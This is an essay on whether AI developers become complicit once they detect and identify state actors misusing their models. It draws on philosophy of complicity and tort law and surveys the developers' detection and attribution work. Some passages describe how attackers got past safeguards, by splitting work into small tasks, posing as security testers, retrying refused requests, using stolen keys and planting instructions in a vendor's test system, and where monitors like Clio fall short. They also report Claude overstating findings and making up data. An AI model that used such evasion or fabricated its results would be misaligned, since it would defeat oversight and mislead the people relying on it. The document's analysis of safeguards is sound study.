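# How detecting AI misuse gives developers knowledge of identified actors, and what that knowledge obliges them to do

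## Complicity, contribution and two kinds of knowledge

Complicity is responsibility for contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. Philosophers and lawyers have mostly developed the idea through cases involving few people, such as a getaway driver, a clerk, or a doctor treating a prisoner whom others torture. Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, raise the question of complicity on a different scale because they serve millions of people they never meet. Some users use the models to spread propaganda under false identities or break into computer networks, and a few do so for a government. Developers look for these users, ban them, and often publish reports on the operations they have shut down. By looking for them, a company that knew only in general that it had harmful customers learns of particular ones.

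Imagine a developer whose security staff are sure that some of its users work for hostile intelligence services. The user base is enormous, other companies have found such users, and it would be a miracle if this one had none. But nobody on the staff can point to a single account. Then, in March, an investigator notices forty accounts that share payment details and working hours and that keep asking for help with deceptive emails to the same foreign ministry. She concludes that one intelligence service runs them all. (An account is a single login, or a single key through which software calls the model. The forty together are a cluster, and the organization behind them is the actor.)

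The model answered these accounts in February just as it did in March, and the emails did the ministry no less damage before anyone noticed them. Yet most people would judge the company quite differently if it kept serving the forty accounts in April. What makes serving them after detection morally different from serving them before?

### What makes a contributor complicit

*On Complicity and Compromise* (Lepora and Goodin 2013) gives an account of complicity detailed enough to apply to this case. Chiara Lepora is a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and Robert Goodin is a philosopher. Their book grew out of an encounter in a war-torn country, where a young soldier asked Lepora whether he should use condoms when committing rape. She said yes, and then had to ask herself whether she had become complicit in what he might do next. A review in *Ethics & International Affairs* says the episode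 sets the tone of the whole book, which is about people who cannot stop a wrong and may have to become involved in it to do any good.

Lepora and Goodin hold that complicity requires a contribution that is causal, or at least potentially causal, to what somebody else does. They place it between two other kinds of involvement in a wrong. People who carry out a wrong together are co-principals, each fully responsible for it, which is worse than complicity. At the other end, some involvement has no causal effect on the wrong. In their précis of the book, *On complicity and compromise*, they suggest that pardoning a wrong wholly in the past may be like that.

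Their minimum standard has three parts. The agent's contribution must be neither involuntary nor accidental. She must know that her act contributes, or be culpably ignorant of that. She must also know that the act she contributes to is wrong, or be culpably ignorant of that. Lepora and Goodin count her ignorance as culpable if she could have found out and should have spent enough time and effort to do so.

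Lepora and Goodin's standard does not require a contributor to share the wrongdoer's purpose, which sets them apart from other philosophers. As they read Christopher Kutz, he defines complicity by a participatory intention, meaning that the accomplice does her part toward an end she shares with others. A developer that bans intelligence operatives whenever it finds them would never meet that test. Lepora and Goodin answer that one can contribute without participating. A householder who gives money to a Boy Scout for his troop's project has contributed to the project without joining the troop. They add that if you hand Sam a match knowing that he will use it to do wrong, his intention carries over into yours, even though you meant only to hand over a match.

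This bar is deliberately low. Someone who clears it has "a case to answer", and she may have a fully satisfactory answer. The review gives the example of Oskar Schindler, who contributed to the German war effort while protecting Jews from the Holocaust, and it warns that some readers will find the approach too liberal or too consequentialist. The leniency matters a great deal for a company with millions of harmless users, because one can call the company complicit in something without concluding that it should have shut down.

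How much blame an accomplice bears is a further matter. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary of the book, sets their factors out as an equation:

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

CB is the blameworthiness of the complicit act. The other terms stand for these factors:

- RF, responsibility, depends on voluntariness, knowledge of the contribution and knowledge of the wrongness.
- BF is the badness of the principal wrong.
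- CF, contribution, takes in how central the act was, how close to the harm, how reversible, and what part the agent had in the planning.
- SP is the extent to which the agent shares the wrongdoer's purpose.

RF multiplies everything else. If either knowledge condition fails, or if the act was not voluntary, blame for complicity is zero however terrible the wrong and however large the contribution. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint knows exactly what he is contributing to and still bears no blame. So knowledge and voluntariness work as thresholds, and badness, contribution and purpose settle how much blame there is for an agent who has crossed them. (Lepora and Goodin leave room for responsibility to vary in degree past the threshold. The summary's scheme, in which an agent simply has the knowledge or lacks it, is too coarse for an investigator who is fairly sure.)

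The developer clearly sells access voluntarily. It doesn't share the purposes of a foreign intelligence service, so the second term of the equation is zero, which leaves responsibility times badness times contribution.

The developer's contribution may well be small. Lepora and Goodin call a contribution essential when the wrong could not have happened without it in any nearby possible world, and potentially essential when the wrong needs it along some paths but not others. If the operatives could have written their emails with a rival's model, or by hand, the developer's contribution was at most potentially essential. The badness factor concerns the wrong itself, not the wrongdoer's character, so learning that a government runs the cluster makes the developer's position worse only if it reveals a worse wrong, for instance that the emails were the opening of a large espionage campaign. For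 the emails already sent, the investigator's finding in March changed neither the contribution nor the badness, and could have changed only the responsibility factor.

But one could say that both knowledge conditions were already met before March, since the staff knew that some users were operatives and that the model was helping them. The match example is convincing because it involves only one match and one Sam. A shopkeeper who sells matches to a whole town, certain that one of his customers is an arsonist, also hands over a match voluntarily and foresees a fire, but few of us would call him an accomplice to it.

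The answer depends on which act one is assessing. The shopkeeper knows that running the shop contributes to arson, but he doesn't know whether this sale to this customer will, and he has no particular reason to find out unless the man smells of petrol. The minimum standard does not settle how finely to divide a continuous business into acts. My reading of the developer's case fails without a way to divide the business, and the most helpful distinction comes from the law of accidents.

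### "Some account" and "this account"

Kenneth Simons, a scholar of tort and criminal law, examined that distinction in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). A driver who keeps going although he knows he will hit a particular pedestrian has individualized knowledge. A builder who begins a large project, knowing from past accident rates that some workers will die, has statistical knowledge. The builder may be as certain as the driver that somebody will die, but he cannot say who.

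For the developer, the difference lies between two sentences that sound alike. "The company knows that some account does this" was true in February. "There is an account that the company knows does this" became true in March. In a logician's notation the first is K(∃x Mx) and the second ∃x K(Mx), where K stands for "the company knows that" and Mx for "x misuses the service". Piling up support for the first sentence never yields the second. The staff could estimate the number of hostile accounts to the last digit and still not know which one to ban. (A related gap, between a strong statistic and proof about a single event, occupies Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*.)

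The law usually treats the builder far more leniently than the driver, and Simons attributes this to the different justifications they need. Someone who goes ahead knowing that a particular person will be hurt needs an exceptionally strong reason, and hardly anyone has one. The builder can defend his project as people defend ordinary risks, by arguing that the bridge is worth having, that he took reasonable precautions, and that each worker faced only a small danger. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practitioners that drafts influential statements of American law, draws a similar line in its Restatement (Third) of Torts. The Restatement treats near certainty of harm as intent, but a comment limits this rule to cases where the actor knows that harm will come to a particular victim, or to someone in a small class within a localized area.

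Leniency toward the builder raises a puzzle about aggregation. Suppose each worker on a site runs a 1 in 2,000 risk of death. Someone who hires one worker can be almost sure that nobody will die. Someone who hires 10,000 should expect five deaths, and if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^10,000, or about 99.3 percent. A remote risk becomes a practical certainty if the project is large enough or a small one is repeated often enough. If knowing that one will cause a death is much worse than risking it, the large builder looks much worse than the small one. But 10,000 small builders with one worker each would also cause five deaths on average, and none of them would know in advance that he would cause one.

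Simons answers the problem by denying that culpability rises merely because risks add up. If each exposure was justified, a long series of them does not become knowing killing when the total risk approaches certainty. That seems right, but scale may still matter, because a large builder sees accident patterns that a small one cannot, and can spread the cost of a safety officer over thousands of workers. He may therefore have to take more precautions, though this does not make him anything like the driver.

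The same arithmetic applies to the developer's position before March. If one account in 100,000 belongs to a hostile service, a company with 1,000 accounts has about a 1 percent chance of serving any, while a company with ten million should expect to serve a hundred. It would be strange to call the large company complicit on that ground alone while clearing 10,000 small companies that together would serve the same number of operatives.

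The analogy with the building site is imperfect, though. The builder cannot name the victims, whose deaths no one need intend, whereas the developer, before investigating, cannot name the wrongdoers, who act deliberately. Even after the investigation, the developer may not know whose passwords they stole. So any special claim that an identified victim has on the driver does not automatically carry over to a company that has identified a culprit.

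Before March, the company's only sure way to stop helping the operatives was to stop serving everyone, and the good the service did for other users was a serious reason not to. Once the investigator has found the forty accounts, the company can close those and leave the rest alone, so the benefit to millions of other users no longer counts in favor of answering *these* requests. Identifying the accounts therefore gives the company the knowledge it lacked and removes its best justification, which is why service in April looks so different from service in February. Whether the company was culpably ignorant in February still depends on what it could and should have found out then.

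### Complicity and exposure

A company may also worry about the investigator's finding because of its exposure, which is how likely it is to be held responsible, in court or in public, and how much it would be harmed as a result, whether or not it is complicit. A developer that keeps no records and knowingly goes on serving a paying intelligence service is complicit, but may never be accused. Another developer acts well by closing a cluster within the hour and publishing what it found, yet its exposure rises when the next day's headlines connect its name with an espionage campaign.

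Lepora and Goodin recount that when the American Law Institute drafted its Model Penal Code, it regarded as very much an open question whether an accomplice must have the purpose of helping or whether knowledge should be enough. A court that requires purpose may clear a company that Lepora and Goodin would say has a case to answer. The review of their book endorses their complaint that people use the word "complicity" loosely as political rhetoric, and such rhetoric can drive away a company's customers even if no court rules against it.

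The case of the forty accounts raises three questions. Does identifying a cluster give the developer individualized knowledge when the evidence consists of shared payment details, working hours and an analyst's confidence? What does the developer's remaining statistical knowledge require it to do about the accounts it has not found? And is a developer that monitors well more exposed to a charge of complicity than one that barely monitors? If so, companies would have a reason to monitor less. The legal doctrine of willful blindness addresses people who deliberately avoid confirming what they believe is probably true, but a company can also search too little without deliberately avoiding any particular fact.

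## How developers detect misuse and trace it to an actor

The long process of tracing forty accounts to one intelligence service usually begins with something small, such as one suspicious conversation or a message from another company.

Developers have reported publicly on this work since February 2024, when OpenAI and Microsoft jointly announced that they had shut down the accounts of five hacking groups they linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish such cases regularly. *Threat Intelligence*, Anthropic's web page about its investigators, lists six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. OpenAI's reports deal mostly with attribution and disruption, so Anthropic's documents are the better guide to the early steps. Nearly all the evidence on every step comes from the developers, who choose which cases to publish.

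### Detection

Developers first screen conversations with automated filters. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are Claude models prompted or specially trained to recognize particular kinds of policy violation. Several can run at once during a conversation, each checking for one kind of harm. When a classifier flags text, Anthropic may block the reply or send the conversation to a human reviewer.

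*Clio* (2024), a paper about an Anthropic tool of the same name, gives some idea of the classifiers' accuracy. The researchers had a Claude model rate how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, from 1 to 5. They grouped the conversations by topic and compared each topic's average rating with the share the classifiers had flagged. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers often flagged requests for help with résumés, perhaps because résumés contain so much personal information, and they flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31 percent of the conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

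These figures provide little information about espionage. The researchers treated the model's rating as the correct answer, so they could not detect mistakes that the rating model and the classifiers shared. A missed flag also does not show that harm followed, since Claude may have refused the request. The most relevant error reported in the paper is probably that the classifiers wrongly flagged several groups of harmless programming questions that touched on security or networking. Many requests from hackers look like requests from network administrators.

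A classifier judges each conversation by itself, so it can miss misuse that is visible only across many. Anthropic's tool Clio has a model summarize each conversation, then groups summaries with similar meanings and labels the groups. A group may include conversations from unrelated people. In one case, Clio grouped a large number of requests from many different accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Staff then investigated the accounts, concluded that they were abusing the service in coordination, and removed them. When Anthropic uses Clio to study how people use Claude in general, it drops small groups to protect privacy. For safety work, it lifts that restriction and lets a few authorized employees trace the results back to individual accounts.

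Clio depends on repetition, so the *Clio* paper warns that the system is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse, however serious. A spam business with hundreds of accounts is therefore much easier to detect than an intelligence officer who opens one account and uses it sparingly. Clio also cannot prove that a kind of misuse is absent, and it leaves out some customers whose contracts forbid Anthropic to retain their data.

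*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a related method for versions of Claude that can operate a computer. A model summarizes each interaction and then summarizes the summaries, so that a reviewer can see what a long series of clicks does as a whole. A request to press a button on a website could be part of a designer's test or part of a scheme to defraud advertisers, and a reviewer who sees only that request can't tell which. The paper presents the method as early research.

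Other leads come from outside the company. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes two. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, tipped Anthropic off about a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic that relied on a single Claude account. A tip from OpenAI about repeat offenders on its own platform led Anthropic to an operation that mass-produced political posts in Kenya. Tips can reveal an actor whose individual requests look innocent, but only if somebody else has already noticed that actor.

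Detection can also come late. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, the attackers split their work into small technical tasks and claimed to be testing defenses for legitimate security firms. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), this deception worked long enough for them to launch the campaign, and only their sustained activity eventually triggered detection in mid-September 2025.

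### Investigation and the linking of accounts

Human investigators next review the flagged or reported activity to learn what the user was doing and how. Anthropic takes no automatic action on Clio's results alone, and designated members of its trust and safety team review the underlying conversations. Software also helps with reviews, as when Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyze the data from GTG-1002. If the flag was right, investigators can then describe the misuse and often identify further accounts.

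Developers group accounts by shared infrastructure, reused instructions and other signs of common control. They can be more confident that accounts belong together than about who owns them. In one Chinese operation that monitored dissidents, Anthropic had high confidence that two groups of accounts with shared infrastructure belonged to the same actor, but only medium confidence that this actor was a contractor with government clients.

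Some links are weaker, such as a shared exit point on a commercial VPN, a service that disguises where a user is. Two operations that Anthropic connected with Chinese municipal security bodies used the same exit point, but unrelated customers may use it too. Investigators who rely too heavily on such traces will implicate strangers, but ignoring the traces may leave part of the operation running.

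An account's membership in a cluster does not show what it was used for. Anthropic tied nine accounts to a small Russia-based team building software for a swarm of attack drones, but eight of them were used only for ordinary freelance work. The number of accounts is also a poor guide to the size of an operation. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news, while a French advertising agency's operation used a single account to supply about 70 fake news sites.

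The account holder may not be the user, because thieves collect and sell the keys that software uses to call a model. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties using only stolen keys, so the hacktivist's requests were mixed with those of the rightful owners. Anthropic's records would at first have shown a legitimate customer behaving oddly, and an investigator who stopped there would have blamed the customer whose key was stolen.

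Even a correctly drawn cluster gives only a partial view of what its members did. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very likely based in Cambodia, for which the main evidence was what the scammers typed. Their inputs suggested that they were targeting hundreds of people at a time, but OpenAI could not verify this. Model outputs can also be wrong. During the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, including passwords that did not work. This hindered the attackers, and presumably also anyone who later read the logs to work out how much they had achieved. Anthropic counted roughly 30 targets but confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

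### Attribution

Anthropic's list of steps includes attribution only "where the evidence allows". Investigators start from a cluster and what its users typed, add any public information they can find, and judge who is behind it. They may attribute the work only to a country, or more specifically to a kind of organization, a named organization, or the officials for whom it was done.

Much of the evidence is ordinary. In February 2026 OpenAI described accounts that drafted emails in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy. Their users typed the simplified Chinese characters of the mainland rather than the traditional ones normally used in Hong Kong, and were mostly active during mainland business hours. OpenAI judged that the accounts had likely originated in China. Users sometimes identify themselves. Iranian propagandists used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to access Claude, and then repeatedly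 told it their locations, institutions and jobs.

Users' language and working hours alone point only to a country of hundreds of millions of people, and a careful operator could imitate both. They become persuasive evidence when they are consistent with each other and with what the users wanted done. In each of the four cases below, the developer published an attribution but not the number of accounts.

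| Case | Published targets or reach | Wording of the attribution | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 (Anthropic, November 2025) | About 30 targets, a handful of intrusions | "Chinese state-sponsored group" | Banned accounts, notified affected organizations and authorities |
| GTG-20006 (Anthropic, September 2026) | More than 20 organizations | "consistent with public reporting" on Midnight Blizzard | Disrupted the activity, shared intelligence where appropriate |
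| Two clusters (OpenAI, June 2026) | Little or no visible engagement | "likely originated in China" | Banned accounts |
| Burke Institute cluster (OpenAI, August 2026) | Mostly small audiences, Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers | "very likely originated in Russia" | Banned accounts |

The attackers in GTG-1002 used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write and run programs, against technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In the full report, Anthropic states as fact that the Chinese state sponsored the group, but in a shorter post under the same title it "assess[es] with high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. Both documents describe the attackers' actions in detail, but neither explains how Anthropic determined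 who they were.

For GTG-20006 Anthropic published more evidence and a weaker claim. One operator was a Russian speaker who used the handle "JackPoterz". The group went after Ukrainian officials, European ministries and embassies, and makers of military drones, and it used AI to rebuild its malicious software whenever security products recognized it. It also broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, so that it could infect the devices of selected guests. Anthropic points out that Microsoft had described this last method in July 2026, in a report on what Microsoft called CaptiveCrunch. From the operator's methods and choice of targets, Anthropic concluded that its attribution was consistent with public reporting that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard. (That is Microsoft's name for a group that the American and British governments identify with Russia's foreign intelligence service.)

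"Consistent with" means only that the evidence fits the hypothesis, and the same evidence may fit others, such as a contractor or a patriotic amateur. Anthropic is less cautious elsewhere in the report, where it puts the case under the heading "Russian espionage" and calls the actor simply "a state espionage operator". It also warns that sophistication, traditionally a clue to a state's involvement, is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an attack, because AI lets amateurs run campaigns that used to need a skilled team. An operator's habits and choice of targets may still be useful evidence.

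OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two clusters of accounts whose users typed in simplified Chinese and reached ChatGPT through VPNs. One cluster produced comments and images blaming data centers for higher electricity bills, in the voices of ordinary Americans. Its users also uploaded work reports about their objectives and strategies for avoiding detection on social media. OpenAI judged that they were likely a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. The other cluster produced cartoons and comments against American tariffs. Its users used terms typical of China's public security system, and one called the social media accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated commenters. OpenAI said it could not establish exactly which institution these users were affiliated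 with.

OpenAI also connected the tariff cluster with a network on X that spread false claims about stolen ChatGPT data. None of the accounts in that network appeared to have posted anything written by OpenAI's models, so OpenAI relied on public behavior, such as accounts from both groups quoting the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours. OpenAI also found overlaps with an older Chinese operation but called them insufficient to establish a connection. That caution was appropriate because propagandists copy one another's pictures.

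The August case began with AI-generated social media posts, which OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) traces to users who typed in Russian, connected through VPNs and told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic sign that they were Russian. The users promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts with an address in Israel and an index of national sovereignty that favored Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. Another article called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", apparently because machine translation had left the Russian or other Slavic word for a traffic light untranslated. But a few real people in Israel may also have represented the institute at conferences, and OpenAI said it could not determine how they were related to the users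 in Russia.

### Disruption, stronger safeguards and sharing

Developers can ban accounts before an investigation is finished. In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. A ban requires much less evidence than an attribution, because using an account to break into computers violates the terms of service no matter who runs it. But a ban may achieve less than the word "disrupted" suggests, because the actor can open new accounts or move to another company's model, and may already have what it wanted. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a system for intercepting the country's phone traffic on behalf of the state intelligence service. The finished system ran on the agency's premises with other models, so Anthropic's ban ended the consultant's design work but did not stop the surveillance.

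Investigators then pass what they learn to the people who build the safeguards, who may add the operation's habits to automated detection or retrain the model on requests that it should have refused. Anthropic admits that there was a good deal to fix. In one of the Chinese surveillance cases, Claude correctly refused a request but complied when the user tried again, and in another it complied across many sessions. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian actor who was building malicious software, but the safeguards were less consistent when the actor broke the work into small pieces. New filters that match the last operation too closely will miss the next actor, while filters that are too broad will block security professionals, whose questions the classifiers already mistake for attacks. To partly address this, Anthropic has a verification program that lets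 professional defenders keep using Claude for security work.

In the last step, the developer shares domain names, network addresses and other identifying details with authorities, other companies and sometimes the public. This often starts an investigation at another company, as when OpenAI's tip about Kenya prompted Anthropic's investigation. The public sees only a selection of cases. Anthropic says its September cases are the most notable and novel misuse it found, not typical misuse, so readers cannot infer from them what an ordinary banned account looks like.

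### The study of 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which Anthropic published in June, analyzes 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and investigations. The study includes only accounts with enough detail about what the user had done to match it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, so the 832 are neither all the accounts banned for this reason nor a random sample of them.

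For each account, they summarized the activity, extracted the techniques and matched them to the catalogue, which gave 13,873 observations. They also scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding up the threat the actor posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. Because they added these rather than multiplying them, working malware with no known victim still gets a substantial score. The score measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

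Most of the activity was preparation. Sixty-nine percent of the accounts used Claude to develop tools for attacks, mainly malware, and 84 percent used it for some form of evasion. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 percent, used it to move between machines inside a network they had already entered. These 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. The number of techniques was a weak guide to danger. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. GTG-1002 stood out because its operators had Claude chain the techniques together with little human direction.

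In the first half of the year, 33.5 percent of the accounts scored as medium risk or higher, and in the second half 56.1 percent did. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. The ratio of riskier to less risky accounts in the sample rose from about 0.50 to about 1.28. If the true mix of users had stayed the same, Anthropic would have had to become about two and a half times better at finding and documenting the riskier accounts relative to the others. That would be a large improvement for six months, so better detection probably isn't the full explanation, but nobody can tell from these accounts alone how much of the rise it explains.

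The authors reply that the activity itself changed, with attackers doing less preparation and more searching through networks they had already entered. This is some evidence of a real shift, though a company that gets better at recognizing intrusions in progress will also find more of them. The authors also conclude that a growing number of people are using AI for cyberattacks, but the study supports this less well. A sample of detected accounts can show what some attackers did, but not how many attackers there were or what share escaped detection. Those who hid their purpose well are also the least likely to have left enough detail to be included.

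A smaller problem is that the paper uses "832 accounts" and "832 actors" interchangeably. Since one person can run 29 accounts, the sample may contain far fewer than 832 people or organizations.

### How far outsiders can check

Anthropic and OpenAI hold the conversations, the login records and, usually, the only evidence linking them to a person, so journalists mostly have to take the companies' attributions on trust. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* relays the September attributions without independent confirmation. It also overstates the reach of the Russian-aligned campaign by saying it "hit" more than 20 government and defense organizations, when Anthropic's figure for GTG-20006 included organizations that appeared only in the actor's plans or reconnaissance.

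Outside evidence supports some attributions. Anthropic banned an account that was building a surveillance platform and concluded that the work was done by or for a commercial vendor called S2T. In 2023, the journalism network Forbidden Stories had published an investigation of S2T that drew on a brochure from leaked Colombian military files. The capabilities in the brochure closely matched what Anthropic saw. This is good corroboration because the journalists had worked from different evidence three years earlier. The corroboration in the Central African case is a little weaker. All Eyes on Wagner confirmed the identities of the people involved, but it had also supplied the tip that started the investigation, so Anthropic did not reach its conclusion entirely on its own.

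In other cases, outside evidence supports only part of the claim. Microsoft's report on hotel Wi-Fi supports the claim that the method GTG-20006 used exists, but not Anthropic's judgment about who used it through Claude. Anyone can confirm that the Burke Institute is a sham by comparing its articles with the originals, but the evidence that its promoters were typing in Russian is in OpenAI's logs. X appears to have suspended the accounts behind the false ChatGPT claims independently of OpenAI, which suggests that the accounts were fake but doesn't show where they came from.

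GTG-1002 is the case most open to criticism. Anthropic named a government as the sponsor of a major espionage campaign, but its report doesn't identify the targets, explain the grounds for the attribution, or include technical indicators that other defenders could search for in their own networks. The next day, Anthropic also had to correct its shorter post, which said the AI had made thousands of requests per second instead of thousands in total, often several per second. A company may have good reasons to withhold evidence, since explaining how it recognized the attackers would help them hide next time. But without that evidence, outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic's "high confidence" is justified.

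The developers' interests make their attributions harder to accept. In September 2026 Anthropic accused several Chinese AI companies, all competitors, of using fraudulent access to Claude to train their own models. American security agencies made a similar accusation against Chinese companies the same week, which gives the general charge some official backing. OpenAI's June report concerned a campaign against data centers, which OpenAI needs, and a network attacking OpenAI itself. The company did say that the campaign exploited concerns many Americans already had and that it attracted almost no audience. Still, OpenAI was the target, the investigator and the only party with the ChatGPT records, and no outsider has publicly confirmed from those records that the users were in China.

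## What the developer knows once an actor has been identified

An investigation can establish that an account is doing harm, that the same people run several accounts, and who those people are. Published reports tend to present these findings together, but each rests on different evidence. A company can be nearly certain of the harm while only guessing who is responsible. Whether the people behind the anti-tariff cartoons really were in China therefore matters less to complicity than one might expect.

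### Harm, common control and identity

In Sneer Review, one of ten cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), a network used ChatGPT to write social media comments on subjects that mattered to the Chinese government. One target was Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist who had criticized China's investments in Balochistan. The network posted a TikTok video falsely accusing her of appearing in a pornographic film, and its users generated comments to post under it. OpenAI counted 220 generated comments, and the video displayed 199 comments. OpenAI could therefore be almost certain that the network had used ChatGPT to smear her.

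OpenAI also had good evidence that the users controlled the social media network. They had drafted a performance review describing how they set up and ran the operation, and the network's behavior closely matched it. The users' identity was much less clear. One claimed in a prompt to work for the Chinese Propaganda Department, but OpenAI had no independent evidence of this.

In another case from the same report, users automated the writing of résumés for invented job applicants and asked how to make a company laptop appear to be in the right country. OpenAI could not determine the users' locations or nationalities. It said only that their behavior was "consistent with" activity that others had publicly attributed to North Korean schemes for placing IT workers in foreign companies. Some of the users may have been contractors hired to fill in applications rather than the people running the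 scheme. OpenAI was also somewhat uncertain about the harm, because it could not tell whether any of the applications had succeeded, but it concluded that the users were attempting a deception.

A developer may also be unsure whether the same actor controls two operations. One example is the possible link between the tariff cartoons and an older Chinese operation. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) attributes the overlap to an X account that had posted material from both. ChatGPT had produced the cartoons whether or not the two operations were connected.

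Anthropic was even less certain about identity in a much more serious case. A user who worked in Chinese and knew no Arabic had Claude profile people in Syria for financial stress and family separation, and singled out those who still had relatives in Xinjiang. The user then tried to recruit some of them to inform on Uyghur units in the Syrian army, with Claude translating their replies as they came in. Anthropic considers the operation aligned with the Chinese government, but has only low confidence that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than a member of it.

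A developer can also know who somebody is without knowing of any harm. If an intelligence officer truthfully gives his name and employer and then asks for help with his daughter's algebra homework, the developer has identified an actor but found no misuse.

### Which of the three complicity requires

Lepora and Goodin's two knowledge conditions for complicity concern the contribution and its wrongness, and neither requires knowing who the wrongdoer is. If you lend a stranger your ladder after he tells you he will use it to burgle the house next door, you can't defend yourself by saying you didn't know who he was. A company that keeps serving an account while it waits to learn more about who is behind it already has the knowledge of harm that complicity requires.

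Sometimes, however, the user's identity is part of what makes the act wrong. One China-based operation used Claude to read 15 to 30 or more news articles a day, score them for political sensitivity and turn them into briefings. A bank's press office might buy a similar service. This one was objectionable because the briefings catalogued dissidents as threats to stability, and some recommended enforcement measures that only a state could carry out. To recognize the wrong, Anthropic had to know that the work was meant for a government that punishes dissidents. It did not need to know which office would receive the briefings or whether a contractor or an official had written the prompts, and it had only medium confidence about the latter. Complicity may require a developer to know what kind of actor it is helping, but will rarely require it to know the actor's name.

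Whether one person controls several accounts can matter in the same way. The Kenyan operation used a single account to request batches of exactly 50 tweets, many of them praising the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. One such tweet from one Kenyan would be ordinary politics, but passing off 50 as the spontaneous opinions of many people was deceptive. Because the user's instructions made this plan explicit, Anthropic could recognize the deception without linking any accounts, though it still does not know exactly who was responsible. If the same person had requested one tweet from each of 50 accounts, the activity on any single account would not have been recognizably wrong, and Anthropic would have had to establish that one person controlled them all before it could know of any harm.

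### Accounts whose owners are victims

Harmful requests can come through an account without its owner sending them, as when a thief uses a customer's stolen key. According to Anthropic, the thief gains something to sell, computing power at the owner's expense, and cover, because the thief's activity appears in the records as the owner's.

Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion group took keys from companies they had broken into and used one for about three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain. Another group slipped malicious instructions into an AI vendor's automated testing system, which exposed the vendor's keys. The group then used those keys to continue its attack on the vendor with AI supplied through the vendor's own account. The hacktivist who targeted European parties wrote software that searched public files for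 exposed keys and rotated requests among the keys it found.

An investigator who blames a stolen key's owner for attacks made with it is still right about the harm. The mistake does not excuse the developer if it keeps answering the requests, because it knows that its model is helping someone break into a network. But the mistake matters a great deal to the customer, who may lose access or come under suspicion for what the thief did. The developer can attribute the harm to a set of requests, but it needs further evidence to attribute it to the account holder.

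Resellers add more layers between an account and the person making a request. Anthropic reports that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, secretly forwarded its customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. One customer, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage of one person and asked whether they were behaving abnormally. Anthropic says the customer thought Kimi was answering. An investigator could correctly identify Moonshot as the actor and still not know which customer's surveillance Claude had assisted.

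### Whether a classifier's score is evidence about an individual

A developer's first evidence about an account is often a number, such as a classifier score. Suppose a conversation scores 0.9, and nine out of ten conversations with that score really are misuse. (The real proportion may be far lower, because misuse is rare.) The developer might then know something about this particular account, or it might know only that the account belongs to a group in which most members misuse the service. In the second case, it would have a more precise version of the statistical knowledge it already had.

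*Liability and Individualized Evidence* (Thomson, 1986) examines a similar problem in civil law. Mrs. Smith is driving home late at night when a cab weaves toward her. She swerves into a parked car and breaks both legs. She could not see the cab's color, but six out of ten cabs in town that night belonged to Red Cab. The probability that one of Red Cab's vehicles caused the accident is therefore 0.6, and a civil plaintiff only has to show that her claim is more probable than not. Yet most people feel uncomfortable about making Red Cab pay.

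A higher probability doesn't remove the discomfort. In another of Thomson's examples, two men independently fire shotguns at a third, one firing 95 pellets and the other five. A single pellet kills him, and nobody can tell whose it was. There is a 0.95 chance that the first man fired it, but she expects readers to be just as reluctant to convict him of murder.

Thomson suspects that people feel the lack of evidence with a suitable causal connection to the defendant's having caused the harm. If a witness says the cab looked red, the cab's being red would explain her impression. If Red Cab had thrown a drunken party for its drivers that evening, the party would explain the accident. The proportion of red cabs on the road neither explains the accident nor is explained by the cab's being red. Statistics can have such a connection too. If a rejected applicant shows that an employer's workforce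 differs sharply in racial makeup from the local population, an intention to discriminate could explain both the figures and his rejection, so Thomson counts the figures as individualized evidence.

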